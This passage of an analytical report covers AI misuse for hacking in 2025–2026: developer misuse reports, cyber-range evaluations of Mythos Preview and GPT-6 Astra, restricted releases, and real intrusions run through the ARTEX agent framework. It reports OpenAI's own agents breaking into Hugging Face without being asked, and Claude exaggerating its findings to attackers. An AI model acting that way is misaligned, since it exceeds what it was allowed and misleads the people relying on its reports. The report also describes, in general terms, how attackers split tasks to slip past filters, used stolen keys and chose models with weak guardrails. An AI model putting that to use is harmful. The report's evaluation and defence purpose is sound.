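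Stolen accounts make the companies' findings about their users even less reliable. Several of the attackers in Anthropic's 2026 cases used access keys stolen from its customers, so their requests appeared to come from the legitimate owners. The French-speaking activist did this for a month. Banning an attacker's own account also does little good if he can keep using other people's.

Careful attackers are probably also harder to catch. The Iranian group that gave Gemini its encryption key was easy to investigate, but a group that asked only narrow technical questions and didn't share its code would look much like an ordinary programmer.

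A developer's interests can also bias which cases it reports. A company can reassure customers by reporting that its model gave hackers nothing new, or advertise its model's power and its own vigilance by reporting that the model gave them new abilities. Anthropic argued in its November 2025 report that the abilities attackers had misused also made Claude crucial for defence. The contrast between OpenAI's modest findings and Anthropic's more dramatic ones could reflect differences in their users, products, investigators or choice of cases. The companies don't publish comparable figures that would show which of these explains it.

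For these reasons, the reports are better evidence that a kind of misuse has happened than of how often it happens. One well-documented case is enough to show that an AI agent can do most of the work of an intrusion. But a developer can't tell how many attackers use agents from the number of accounts it has banned unless it also knows how many attackers it missed.

### How misuse reports affect later tests

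Developers use these findings mainly to improve their safeguards. Google DeepMind strengthened Gemini and its filters after Google's 2025 investigations, and Anthropic began automatically blocking activities such as ransomware development on its most capable models. Security professionals need to do some of the same things as attackers, so Anthropic also created a verification programme that lets them continue their work.

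The findings can also change what developers test before a release. In October 2025, OpenAI wrote that its safety teams used information from banned accounts to improve their "threat modeling", according to The Washington Times (2025). Threat modelling means working out who might attack and how, which helps developers decide which abilities to test. Rodriguez and colleagues had already used Google's records of misuse to choose their hacking challenges.

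Of the accounts that Anthropic banned, 84.4 per cent had used Claude for some form of evasion, a finding that later supported the same team's complaint that tests had neglected evasion. It was the most common kind of help these users wanted, and a developer that tested only exploits would have missed it.

GTG-1002 showed that simple tests, like Meta's ransomware simulation, are a poor measure of what skilled attackers can do once they have written software to coordinate many copies of a model. Guru and colleagues wanted MITRE to add such coordination to its catalogue, which had no category for it. They also described Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic studied the hacking abilities of its most capable model before offering it to the wider public. Testers could not have learned what to expect from records of past misuse, because no attacker had used the model yet.

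## Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra: test results that limited a release

In 2026, two developers limited the release of new models because the models were so good at hacking. Anthropic decided in April not to offer Claude Mythos Preview to the public. OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra over the summer, then released it in September in a version that refuses advanced hacking work for most users.

### How developers assess a model in 2026

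A pre-release assessment of hacking now has about six steps, several of which have their own chapters in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). The developer starts with a threat model, then measures what the model can do with its safeguards off and compares the results with a capability threshold. If the model has crossed the threshold, the developer strengthens the safeguards and has people and other models try to defeat them. It then decides who gets access, often starting with a small group. After release, it monitors how people use the model and closes abusive accounts.

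OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes these steps for GPT-6 Astra. The threat model covered malicious users and attacks the model might carry out unasked, as OpenAI's agents had done during a test in July. Only the first danger is misuse, but OpenAI had to guard against both before releasing Astra.

OpenAI assessed GPT-4 without a stated threshold. The main change since then is that by 2026 it had a written threshold that outsiders could compare with the published evidence, although OpenAI still decided whether a model met it.

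### Hacking puzzles and exploit tests

The simplest capability tests are hacking puzzles called capture-the-flag challenges. The model has to find a weakness in a small system and use it to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". These puzzles are easy to score, and models have improved at them quickly. Particle News' *OpenAI flags rising cyber risk in next models* reports that OpenAI's internal scores rose from 27 per cent for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76 per cent for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max three months later. In tests by the UK's AISI, no model could complete an expert-level puzzle before April 2025. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded at 73 per cent of them.

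A puzzle tests one skill at a time, and the solver knows that a solution exists. An intruder in a company network may have to link dozens of steps across many machines without knowing whether any route leads to the target data.

AISI also uses its puzzles to estimate the length of the tasks a model can complete reliably, as METR does with programming tasks. In February 2026, it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than the trend. The tests could no longer measure by how much, because only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though AISI had limited how much text it could process.

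In an exploit-building test, the model receives a vulnerability, or software that contains one, and must write code that takes advantage of it. Testers usually give partial credit, because making a program crash is much easier than taking control of it. The main difficulty is that a working exploit for a well-known vulnerability may be in the model's training data. Testers can avoid this by using recent vulnerabilities or asking the model to find new ones. The test leaves out much of a crime, including choosing a victim, staying hidden and getting paid.

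### AISI's 32-step attack

Cyber ranges test whether a model can combine these skills. AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, is the simulated company network it later used to compare open-weight models. The full attack on this network has 32 steps, from exploring it to taking it over completely. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32.

| Model | Full attacks completed | Average steps completed |
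|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | not given |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, or 3 of 10 in a later AISI report | not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI's figure) | 7 of 10 | not given |

Ten attempts are too few to rank the models that succeeded. Three successes in ten could reflect a true success rate of about 7 to 65 per cent, and six in ten could reflect one of about 26 to 88 per cent. The evidence that models had improved since Opus 4.6 is stronger, because earlier models had failed in dozens of attempts and Mythos Preview also got further on average.

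The later version of Mythos Preview also completed AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. This range includes industrial control systems, but the first version had got stuck in the ordinary office systems that came before them. So a developer that tests an early version and releases a later one can underestimate what it is releasing. The Alignment Research Center had the same problem with GPT-4. AISI allowed each attempt up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models process), and performance was still rising at that limit.

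Both ranges were easier than a well-defended company. The model started inside the network, and no defenders were looking for it. The network also lacked common defensive tools, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once it had access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* says more broadly that tests in artificial environments give only a limited understanding of real-world use.

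### What Anthropic found in Mythos Preview

Anthropic's own tests concentrated on finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a repeat of an earlier experiment with flaws in the part of Firefox that runs websites' code. Opus 4.6 had produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The team did not give the exact number of attempts, but the difference is too large to look like chance at any plausible number.

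The team also ran the models on roughly a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst failure each model caused in a project on a scale from 1, a basic crash, to 5, complete control of the program. Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once and no higher, while Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten programs that had the latest security updates.

Existing tests had become too easy, so Carlini and colleagues asked the model to look for unknown vulnerabilities. An agent read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to check and then wrote a report. A second agent discarded trivial findings. The oldest flaw the model found was 27 years old and could crash computers running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could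 have predicted which run would succeed.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Outsiders could confirm very few of these in April, because fewer than 1 per cent had been fixed and publishing the rest would have helped attackers. Security contractors hired by Anthropic had reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89 per cent of them. But Anthropic sent the most serious-looking reports for review first, so the unreviewed ones may contain more mistakes.

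For some of the secret findings, Anthropic published a hash of the report, a short code calculated from its text. When Anthropic releases the report, anyone can recalculate the hash and check that the text hasn't changed. A match would show that Anthropic had the report in April, but not that the flaw was dangerous.

The strongest hint of how the model might help beginners is an anecdote. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way to take over a program remotely, and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. Carlini and colleagues don't say how many engineers tried or how many failed, so the anecdote suggests capability uplift but doesn't measure it. The engineers also already had technical skills, like the beginners in Meta's trial.

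Anthropic had not trained Claude Mythos Preview specifically for hacking. Carlini and colleagues attribute its new abilities to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, and AISI saw the same pattern across the industry, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. If they are right, leaving hacking out of a model's training won't prevent these abilities, because they come from general skills that customers want for ordinary programming.

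### From Project Glasswing to Mythos 5

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but had no plans for a general release. Instead, it gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so they could find and fix flaws in important software. The 11 launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source groups.

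In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write that Claude Mythos Preview's ability to combine several flaws into a complete attack worried them most and was one of the main reasons for restricting its release. Carlini and colleagues expected such models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run. They compared them with fuzzers, programs that feed software random data until it crashes. Fuzzers helped attackers find flaws, but defenders now use them routinely. Attackers might still have the advantage at first, so Anthropic wanted to give defenders a head start.

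Within a month, AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had also completed the 32-step attack, and Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that defenders were losing their head start faster than expected. But AISI tests models without their usual protections, so a similar score doesn't mean that criminals had the same help.

In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, its restricted cybersecurity program, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also had access. *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (Tomolia, 2026) gives Anthropic's count of more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws that partners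 had found by then, whether or not they had been fixed.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* said that a general release would need very strong safeguards, which neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. Later that month, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and kept Claude Mythos 5 for approved users. This let the company sell a powerful general model without giving everyone access to Mythos 5's hacking abilities.

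Anthropic then widened access to the restricted models in stages. Its verification programme for security professionals had until then covered only Opus and Sonnet models. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* described plans to give more defenders access to the model and an offer of $35 million in credits to help secure open-source software. On 6 October, Anthropic reorganised the programme into three tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.1. Security teams apply for the tier that suits their work, and Glasswing members moved to one called Specialized Access. Anthropic was still describing the programme this way in late November.

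None of the hacking cases in Anthropic's September report involved Fable or Mythos. This is consistent with the restrictions working, but attackers may also have kept using models they already knew. The report covered activity only up to August, when Fable 5 had been public for about two months.

### How OpenAI's rating rose to Critical

OpenAI rated GPT-4o's hacking ability Low in 2024, on the four-level scale it then used. In August 2025, it placed gpt-oss below High. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model it treated as High, which it did as a precaution. It gave its first Critical rating to Astra seven months later.

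OpenAI's framework rates a model Critical if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that the model can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical, real-world systems and build working exploits for them without human help. "Hardened" means that the owners have made a system difficult to attack. The second is that the model, given only a broad goal, can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish.

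On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had.

The evidence came from standard tests and expert assessments. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous flagship, had scored 78.5 per cent, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI's new Astra model can code better*. OpenAI worried that some of the answers had been in Astra's training data, so it built a second test from 20 serious vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs websites' code. These were disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended on 30 April. Astra again did much better than Sol, and it used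 two previously unknown V8 flaws during the test.

In the expert assessments, Astra found new flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer when someone opened a file. It also found several flaws in a hardened operating system that together gave an ordinary user full control.

This evidence fits the first condition, though it doesn't clearly establish that Astra could do the same to "many" critical systems. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by the AI security lab Irregular, was more cautious. It concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. OpenAI and Irregular may have used different targets or defined "hardened" differently. OpenAI could have cited this uncertainty to argue for a lower rating, but in this case it chose the more restrictive reading of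 its own rule.

In Irregular's tests, Astra averaged 100 per cent success in simulated network attacks, up from Sol's 94 per cent, and 100 per cent in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85 per cent. In evasion, it scored 52 per cent, compared with Sol's 51 per cent. Banned Claude users had sought help with evasion more than any other kind of help, so Astra's gains in breaking into systems may help a real intruder less than the other scores suggest.

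### What OpenAI paused, tested and released

Some of the delay came from a break-in by OpenAI's own agents and had little to do with criminals. In July, the agents broke into Hugging Face without being asked to. Astra had not taken part, but OpenAI stopped certain training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and tightened the isolation and monitoring of its systems. It held back larger training runs for future versions longer, restarting the largest on 28 August, and was still holding back some smaller experiments in September.

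To prevent misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests, used automated filters to check what passed through the system, and investigated suspicious accounts afterwards. The filters look beyond the current conversation, which matters because GTG-1002, the espionage group that used Claude, had divided its attacks into tasks that each looked harmless. Astra refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers risky.

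Astra refused 91.5 per cent of test requests designed to get round a model's refusals, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. About one request in twelve still got past Astra's own training, so the filters and account checks had to catch it. OpenAI judged that its safeguards together reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release. The refusal rate alone can't confirm that judgement, because it covers only the methods the testers tried.

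OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, first to a limited group and then to most paying customers. Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI excluded the free and cheapest plans. The public version will review code for security problems but refuses more advanced work, such as writing an exploit to prove that a flaw is real. OpenAI warned that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

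Approved defenders get more help through a programme called Daybreak, which has two tiers. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* recommends that most of them use Daybreak Blue, which supports finding vulnerabilities, analysing malware and responding to attacks. Daybreak Red is for people who test systems by attacking them with permission, and offers them models trained specifically for security research. At launch, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work, and access through Daybreak Blue was to follow.

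On 5 November, OpenAI added GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for authorised vulnerability research and also rated Critical. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports that selected Daybreak Red customers got it first and that OpenAI planned to offer it to the rest over the following weeks. OpenAI also extended early Astra access through Daybreak Blue to more organisations and to individual researchers. By default, customers can connect their own software to GPT-6 Cyber only from an approved network. This should make a stolen access key much less useful to attackers like those who had been using other people's Claude accounts.

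### The Zero Energy range

On 1 December, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a much harder range that simulates the network of a fictional research company. AISI had spent five months building it with help from the security firm SpecterOps and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Unlike The Last Ones, the network had strong security controls and no route that the designers had deliberately left open. The model started with a connection to the network but no password, and had to take control of the research division's Windows systems.

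AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed on its hardened cyber range. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had released in November, succeeded in all 12 attempts. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The original Astra succeeded in every run it completed, but its success rate may be overstated because incomplete runs were not counted. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a typical success took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for the original.

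AISI gave the models a goal but no method, and they ran experiments, built tools and devised new techniques to reach it. AISI had never seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. It is closer to OpenAI's second condition for Critical than any evidence OpenAI published in September.

Nobody monitored the test network or responded to alarms, although individual machines had automatic protection. AISI had turned off one Windows security feature because it did not work properly in the simulation, and the software lacked recent updates. The network was also small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most companies rely on. A configuration mistake let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the machines outside them, which made the start easier than AISI intended. Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed, so the mistake probably doesn't explain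 the difference between the models.

AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards and did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. The result is therefore evidence of the models' capability, but provides little evidence of what a criminal could get from the public version. The NCSC cautioned that the result didn't prove AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But the NCSC also thought Zero Energy might be more secure than many real company networks, so the simulation may be harder to break into than the targets criminals usually choose.

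Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* took the results to mean that the Astra models were far better than Mythos Preview at finding ways into a network, but AISI had not compared them on the same test. RFJ's *OpenAI pulvérise un test de cybersécurité ultra difficile* (2026) reports that AISI planned to run other companies' models on Zero Energy later.

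### Two ways to restrict a model

Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public, while OpenAI released Astra but restricted some of its uses. Anthropic's approach depends mainly on choosing trustworthy customers. *Section 3*, a summary of the hacking chapter in the Mythos Preview system card, says the company also monitored how these customers used the model. OpenAI has to rely much more on filters and refusals, because Astra is open to millions of people who may try to get round them, but ordinary customers can use it for anything that isn't restricted.

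Timing explains part of the difference. In April, Anthropic thought nobody had safeguards good enough for a general release. OpenAI had five more months to develop its own, and had tested them by September. Anthropic's capability thresholds also concerned weapons and automated AI research, so it had to make a new judgement about Mythos Preview, while OpenAI based its decision on a hacking threshold already in its framework.

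Both companies assessed products they wanted to sell. OpenAI wrote the definition of Critical, decided that Astra met it and judged its own safeguards sufficient. A company under commercial pressure might underrate a model's dangers or overrate its protections. *That Mythos moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, reports that governments wanted independent checks after Anthropic's announcement. AISI provided one, using tests it had also run on earlier models. OpenAI could also cite Irregular's evaluation. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said Astra had gone through a voluntary White House review and that officials had not asked for changes to its safeguards, according to Cumhuriyet's *OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra modelini duyurdu! Üst düzey güvenlik açıklarını buluyor*.

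These checks provide much stronger evidence about the models' capabilities than about their safeguards. AISI and Irregular measured what the models could do, and AISI tested them with the safeguards off. But whether the public can use Astra safely depends on how well its safeguards work, and most of the published evidence on that comes from OpenAI.

Another objection is that restricted access favours the companies a developer chooses. Several of Anthropic's launch partners sell security products or compete with other software firms that had to wait for access, and CX Today reported growing tension over who receives these models. A small company outside the programme may run equally vulnerable software. Anthropic responded by starting with systems that very large numbers of people depend on, then adding organisations, funding open-source projects and accepting applications. It also suggested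 that an independent body might eventually run such work. OpenAI opened a tier to individual researchers. A developer still decides who qualifies, however. Many defenders complained during 2026 that models refused their legitimate requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

Widening access has risks too, since staff at each new organisation might misuse the model and someone might steal their accounts. The restrictions also have only a temporary effect. If open-weight models continued to lag by the four to seven months that AISI estimated in July, one with Astra's abilities would appear between January and April 2027.

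Critics also suspected that warnings about a model's power were a way to sell it. Quinn, writing after AISI's first results, called Mythos "much-hyped" and stressed that AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. OpenAI said it had announced Astra's possible rating in August because the public and security researchers ought to know. A sincere warning can also help sales, so readers can't tell from a company's motives whether the danger is real.

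Results that other people can check are more useful. AISI confirmed a large improvement in Mythos Preview but tested it only on weakly defended networks. Its findings therefore support Anthropic's claim of a major advance better than they support the company's broader warnings about the world's software. In an early campaign with GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated high severity. Mozilla had no incentive to make its own browser look unsafe, and by early November it had released fixes for many of the flaws.

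## ARTEX: AI-run intrusions in autumn 2026

In the Zero Energy tests, the strongest available models took over a simulated network. The real intrusions that prompted an FBI warning in November 2026 mostly used much cheaper models, connected to a free program called ARTEX.

### How ARTEX works

ARTEX is a tool for penetration testing, in which security staff attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. A developer using the name Autumn-27 published it on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026. According to TechRadar's *European Commission says it was hacked by attackers using AI tools*, ARTEX adds AI to ScopeSentry, the same developer's earlier program, which maps an organisation's systems and scans them for flaws.

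ARTEX has no AI model of its own. The operator connects it to another company's model, names a target and sets a goal in ordinary language. According to Black Engineer's *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks*, a planning agent then picks a task, a second agent carries it out with conventional security tools and records the results, and the planner uses those results to pick the next task. The cycle repeats until the agents reach the goal. Shivam's *ARTEX explained* contrasts this with conventional tools, which follow predefined scans or commands. The operator can watch ARTEX's progress on a web console and step in.

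GTG-1002, the espionage group that misused Claude in 2025, had to build its own software for coordinating agents. A year later, anyone could download such software.

ARTEX's developer, Autumn-27, took it off GitHub on 8 October, after reports that hackers were using it. According to Republic World's *China-Aligned Hackers Used AI Tool To Target Over 2,250 Cloud Environments Worldwide*, the developer condemned the misuse, denied any part in the attacks and ended public updates. But people had already copied and modified the code, and the developer could not recall those copies, just as Meta could not recall its leaked LLaMA weights. A commercial version, ARTEX PRO, was also available.

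### Why exposed consoles are not a count of attackers

The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert published on 13 November, reports that anyone could reach more than 1,600 ARTEX consoles over the internet in early November. According to Shivam, Check Point identified 2,557 systems that had hosted a console at some point, 1,608 of which were still publicly accessible.

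The number of attackers could be higher or lower than 1,600. Some of these consoles probably belonged to companies testing their own systems, or to researchers and curious programmers, and a single gang may have run several. The count also leaves out attackers who kept their consoles on private networks.

TechRadar reports that Censys, a firm that scans the internet, found roughly 1,500 installations, about 10 per cent of which were also running at least one program commonly used in attacks. That subset, about 150 machines, is a better guide to criminal use than the full count, but still a rough one, because penetration testers use some of the same programs and attackers may keep theirs on a different machine.

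### The South Korean thefts

The clearest harm was in South Korea, where attackers stole personal information about roughly 67,000 people from financial institutions. iAfrica reports that the targets were Shinhan, KB Kookmin and Hana banks, and that a Chinese-speaking attacker combined ARTEX with Claude Code. According to Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*, CrowdStrike made the link to Claude Code and thought the suspect was probably based in China. The FBI described the attacks as financially motivated, but the amount of data stolen doesn't show whether the attacker made any money.

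In a separate case, South Korean police arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations and the theft of about 8.2 million records. iAfrica reports that the suspects mostly used ARTEX. One person can appear in many records, so the theft may have affected far fewer than 8.2 million people.

### ConnectWise Cloud Backup

ConnectWise sells software to companies that manage other firms' computers. Its Cloud Backup service copies customers' emails and files from Microsoft 365, where each organisation has a separate area called a tenant. Help Net Security's *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service after attackers abuse its Microsoft 365 access* (2026) explains that customers had given the service permission to read and change their data without anyone signing in. In October 2026, attackers obtained a single credential, similar to a password, that opened every tenant that had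 granted this permission.

Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributed the campaign to Storm-0940, its name for a group it describes as aligned with the Chinese state. The group ran two operations, which news reports sometimes merged. From 10 to 14 October, it tried to guess passwords at eight organisations and failed every time. Then it used stolen ConnectWise credentials to try to enter customers' tenants. Huntress, a security firm that monitors smaller businesses, counted some of the results.

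| What was counted | Number | Counted by |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts subjected to password guessing | 327, with no successes | Microsoft |
| Tenants the group tried to enter with stolen credentials | More than 2,250 | Microsoft |
| Tenants with sign-in activity from the attackers' address | Almost 1,000 | Huntress |
| Tenants where those sign-ins succeeded | More than 300 | Huntress |
| Tenants with confirmed unauthorised access by 16 October | 162 | Huntress |

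Huntress published the figures of almost 1,000 and more than 300 a day after it had confirmed the 162. Microsoft cautioned that a successful sign-in did not necessarily mean the attackers had looked at or copied customer data. ConnectWise could not tell whether they had, because it cannot see into its customers' tenants, according to iTnews' *Stolen ConnectWise 'SkyKick' credential exposed Microsoft 365 tenants*.

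The FBI's original alert overstated the attack by saying that the compromise had "enabled access to" more than 2,250 tenants. Microsoft had written that the group attempted to sign in to them. The text that Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprinted on 19 November agrees with Microsoft, referring instead to "attempted sign-ins". A count of 2,250 breaches would be about 14 times the number Huntress had first confirmed.

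The reported speed is also misleading. The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* quotes Microsoft as saying the group tried to enter the 2,250 tenants at 2,900 attempts a minute. But Microsoft gave the same rate for the peak of the failed password guessing on 11 October, before the credential attack. Tom's Hardware reports that the group made more than 200 sign-ins with the stolen credentials in just under four minutes, or a little over 50 a minute. Microsoft's sentence seems to combine the targets of the credential attack with the speed of the earlier password guessing.

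It is hard to tell how much AI contributed. Microsoft said ARTEX sped up scanning, password guessing and the misuse of applications' permissions. Huntress noticed that the sign-ins moved from customer to customer in a fixed order, a few seconds apart, but an ordinary script could also do this. AI may have been more useful inside the tenants, where the attackers had to adapt to each customer's systems. They explored some tenants and changed credentials and administrators' powers. In one, they created credentials that would have stayed valid until 2028.

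Microsoft wrote that some of Storm-0940's intrusions had gone from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. That left defenders little time to respond. ConnectWise had not explained how the attackers stole the credential that opened so many of its customers' tenants at once, so it is unclear whether AI carried out that theft, the most valuable part of the work.

ConnectWise also said a group aligned with the Chinese state appeared to be responsible. It based this partly on intelligence from Microsoft, so its statement is not fully independent of Microsoft's attribution.

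### Vapor Panda and the European Commission

CrowdStrike reported that Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group, had also used ARTEX. According to iAfrica, Vapor Panda targeted more than 200 organisations in 14 countries and compromised at least nine. The Vanguard USA, also citing CrowdStrike, reports that the group breached about 140 targets in 11 days.

These accounts imply success rates of under 5 per cent (nine out of 200) and 70 per cent (140 out of 200). CrowdStrike may have counted systems in one figure and organisations in the other, or a reporter may have described attempted attacks as breaches. The lower figure is safer to use because it is a minimum, which may rise as investigators learn more.

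The European Commission confirmed that attackers had targeted some of its systems. TechRadar, citing Politico, says the attack lasted ten days and disrupted the Commission's systems for staff records and medical reimbursements. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, said the attackers had used ARTEX. Nobody had publicly identified them, and the Commission was still investigating whether they had stolen staff data. The Commission had taken several applications offline as a precaution, so its own response may have caused some of the disruption.

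The FBI published its alert during a series of large outages in the United States that affected Microsoft 365, air travel and major banks. Some people blamed AI. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) reported on 17 November that no evidence had emerged linking any of the outages to ARTEX, although the full circumstances of some were still unclear.

### The models attackers chose

ARTEX operators can connect it to Claude, GPT, Grok or several Chinese models. The FBI found that Chinese models were the most common on attackers' installations, with DeepSeek's Flash models by far the most used. It said they were popular because they balanced ability with low cost, and because of a "lack of observable guardrails" when the operator described the work as penetration testing. AISI had also found in July that the safeguards on another DeepSeek model, V4-Pro, were little obstacle.

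The attackers whose choices investigators can see may not be typical. Check Point got into the databases of ten ARTEX installations because the operators had configured them badly. Operators that careless may also be more likely to pick the cheapest model, while a careful spy agency might use a stronger one and secure its database.

Even so, the popularity of a cheap model suggests that many of these attacks did not require the best available hacking ability. To find a password that a company has left in public code, an attacker mainly needs a tool that will keep searching, and a cheap model can search for longer on the same budget.

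Some attackers avoided paying for models. Amazon runs decoy computers, some of which imitate the services that programs use to send requests to AI models. ARTEX agents sent requests to these decoys between 3 October and 5 November. Models generally don't remember earlier requests, so an agent has to include a record of its work so far in each new one. This let Amazon read the attackers' campaign records.

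The most prominent campaign stole access keys for AI models and used them to pay for the AI that searched for more keys. The Vanguard USA reports that Amazon had moderate confidence that various groups linked to China were responsible for the activity it recorded. According to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks*, Amazon could not verify the agents' reports of what they had achieved on other systems. This matters because Claude often exaggerated its findings when GTG-1002 used it.

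These choices limit what any one developer's safeguards can achieve. If Anthropic blocked every request from ARTEX, an attacker could connect a DeepSeek model instead and continue with the same software. If DeepSeek then closed his account, he could use a copy of an open-weight model on another company's servers. He could also use a key stolen from a customer, as several attackers had done with Claude.

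Safeguards on the strongest models still matter when an attack needs abilities that cheaper models lack. They can also deny attackers a convenient tool, and the reported use of Claude Code against South Korean banks suggests that some attackers want one. But when several cheap models are good enough for the attack, the attacker needs only one that doesn't refuse the request.

### Whether beginners can now run complex attacks

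The FBI wrote that ARTEX lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against several targets at once. The UK's NCSC sounded much calmer on 24 November. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the agency's view that none of the weaknesses under attack were new, and that the agents' tools offered nothing beyond what a typical attacker already had.

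The two agencies were mostly describing different things. The FBI was judging how much skill an operator needs, while the NCSC was looking at the weaknesses and the conventional tools that the agents operate. A beginner who couldn't use those tools before might now be able to have an agent use them, even though none of the tools or weaknesses are new.

The NCSC also said that the frameworks contributed to "an uplift in capability". It said they work faster than people, search exhaustively, learn immediately from failures and cost little to run at scale. Most of this is what Rodriguez and colleagues call throughput uplift. The FBI claimed both throughput uplift and capability uplift for beginners.

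The published ARTEX cases support the claim that AI speeds up attackers much better than the claim that it helps beginners. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that used the program to "accelerate their existing workflows". Microsoft's naming system links two of them to North Korea and two to China. The fifth, Storm-0940, has been active since 2021. The sixth, Storm-3358, is a criminal group that began using ARTEX against financial companies in October, according to Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026). State hackers are not beginners, and the other two groups probably weren't either, since they already had workflows to speed up.

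The South Korean suspects might include beginners, but the published accounts don't establish how skilled they were. The Cambridge forum study provides little evidence on this, because its data end in the month ARTEX came out.

The FBI's claim is still plausible, since RAND's researchers had reached a similar conclusion about the agents available in April. Researchers could test it directly by giving one group of beginners ARTEX and another group conventional tools, then comparing how many of the same practice targets each group broke into. Until someone does this, or police publish more about the people they arrest, the FBI's statement is better evidence of what ARTEX makes possible than of who has used it.

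The weaknesses were often simple. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* lists leaked or default passwords, badly configured systems and poorly protected connections between programs. Black Engineer describes a case, which it links to the security firm Barracuda, that began with an unused cloud access key. The attackers then compromised about ten cloud accounts in 44 hours before anyone detected them. A person could have found the key, but might not have had the patience to search everywhere it might be.

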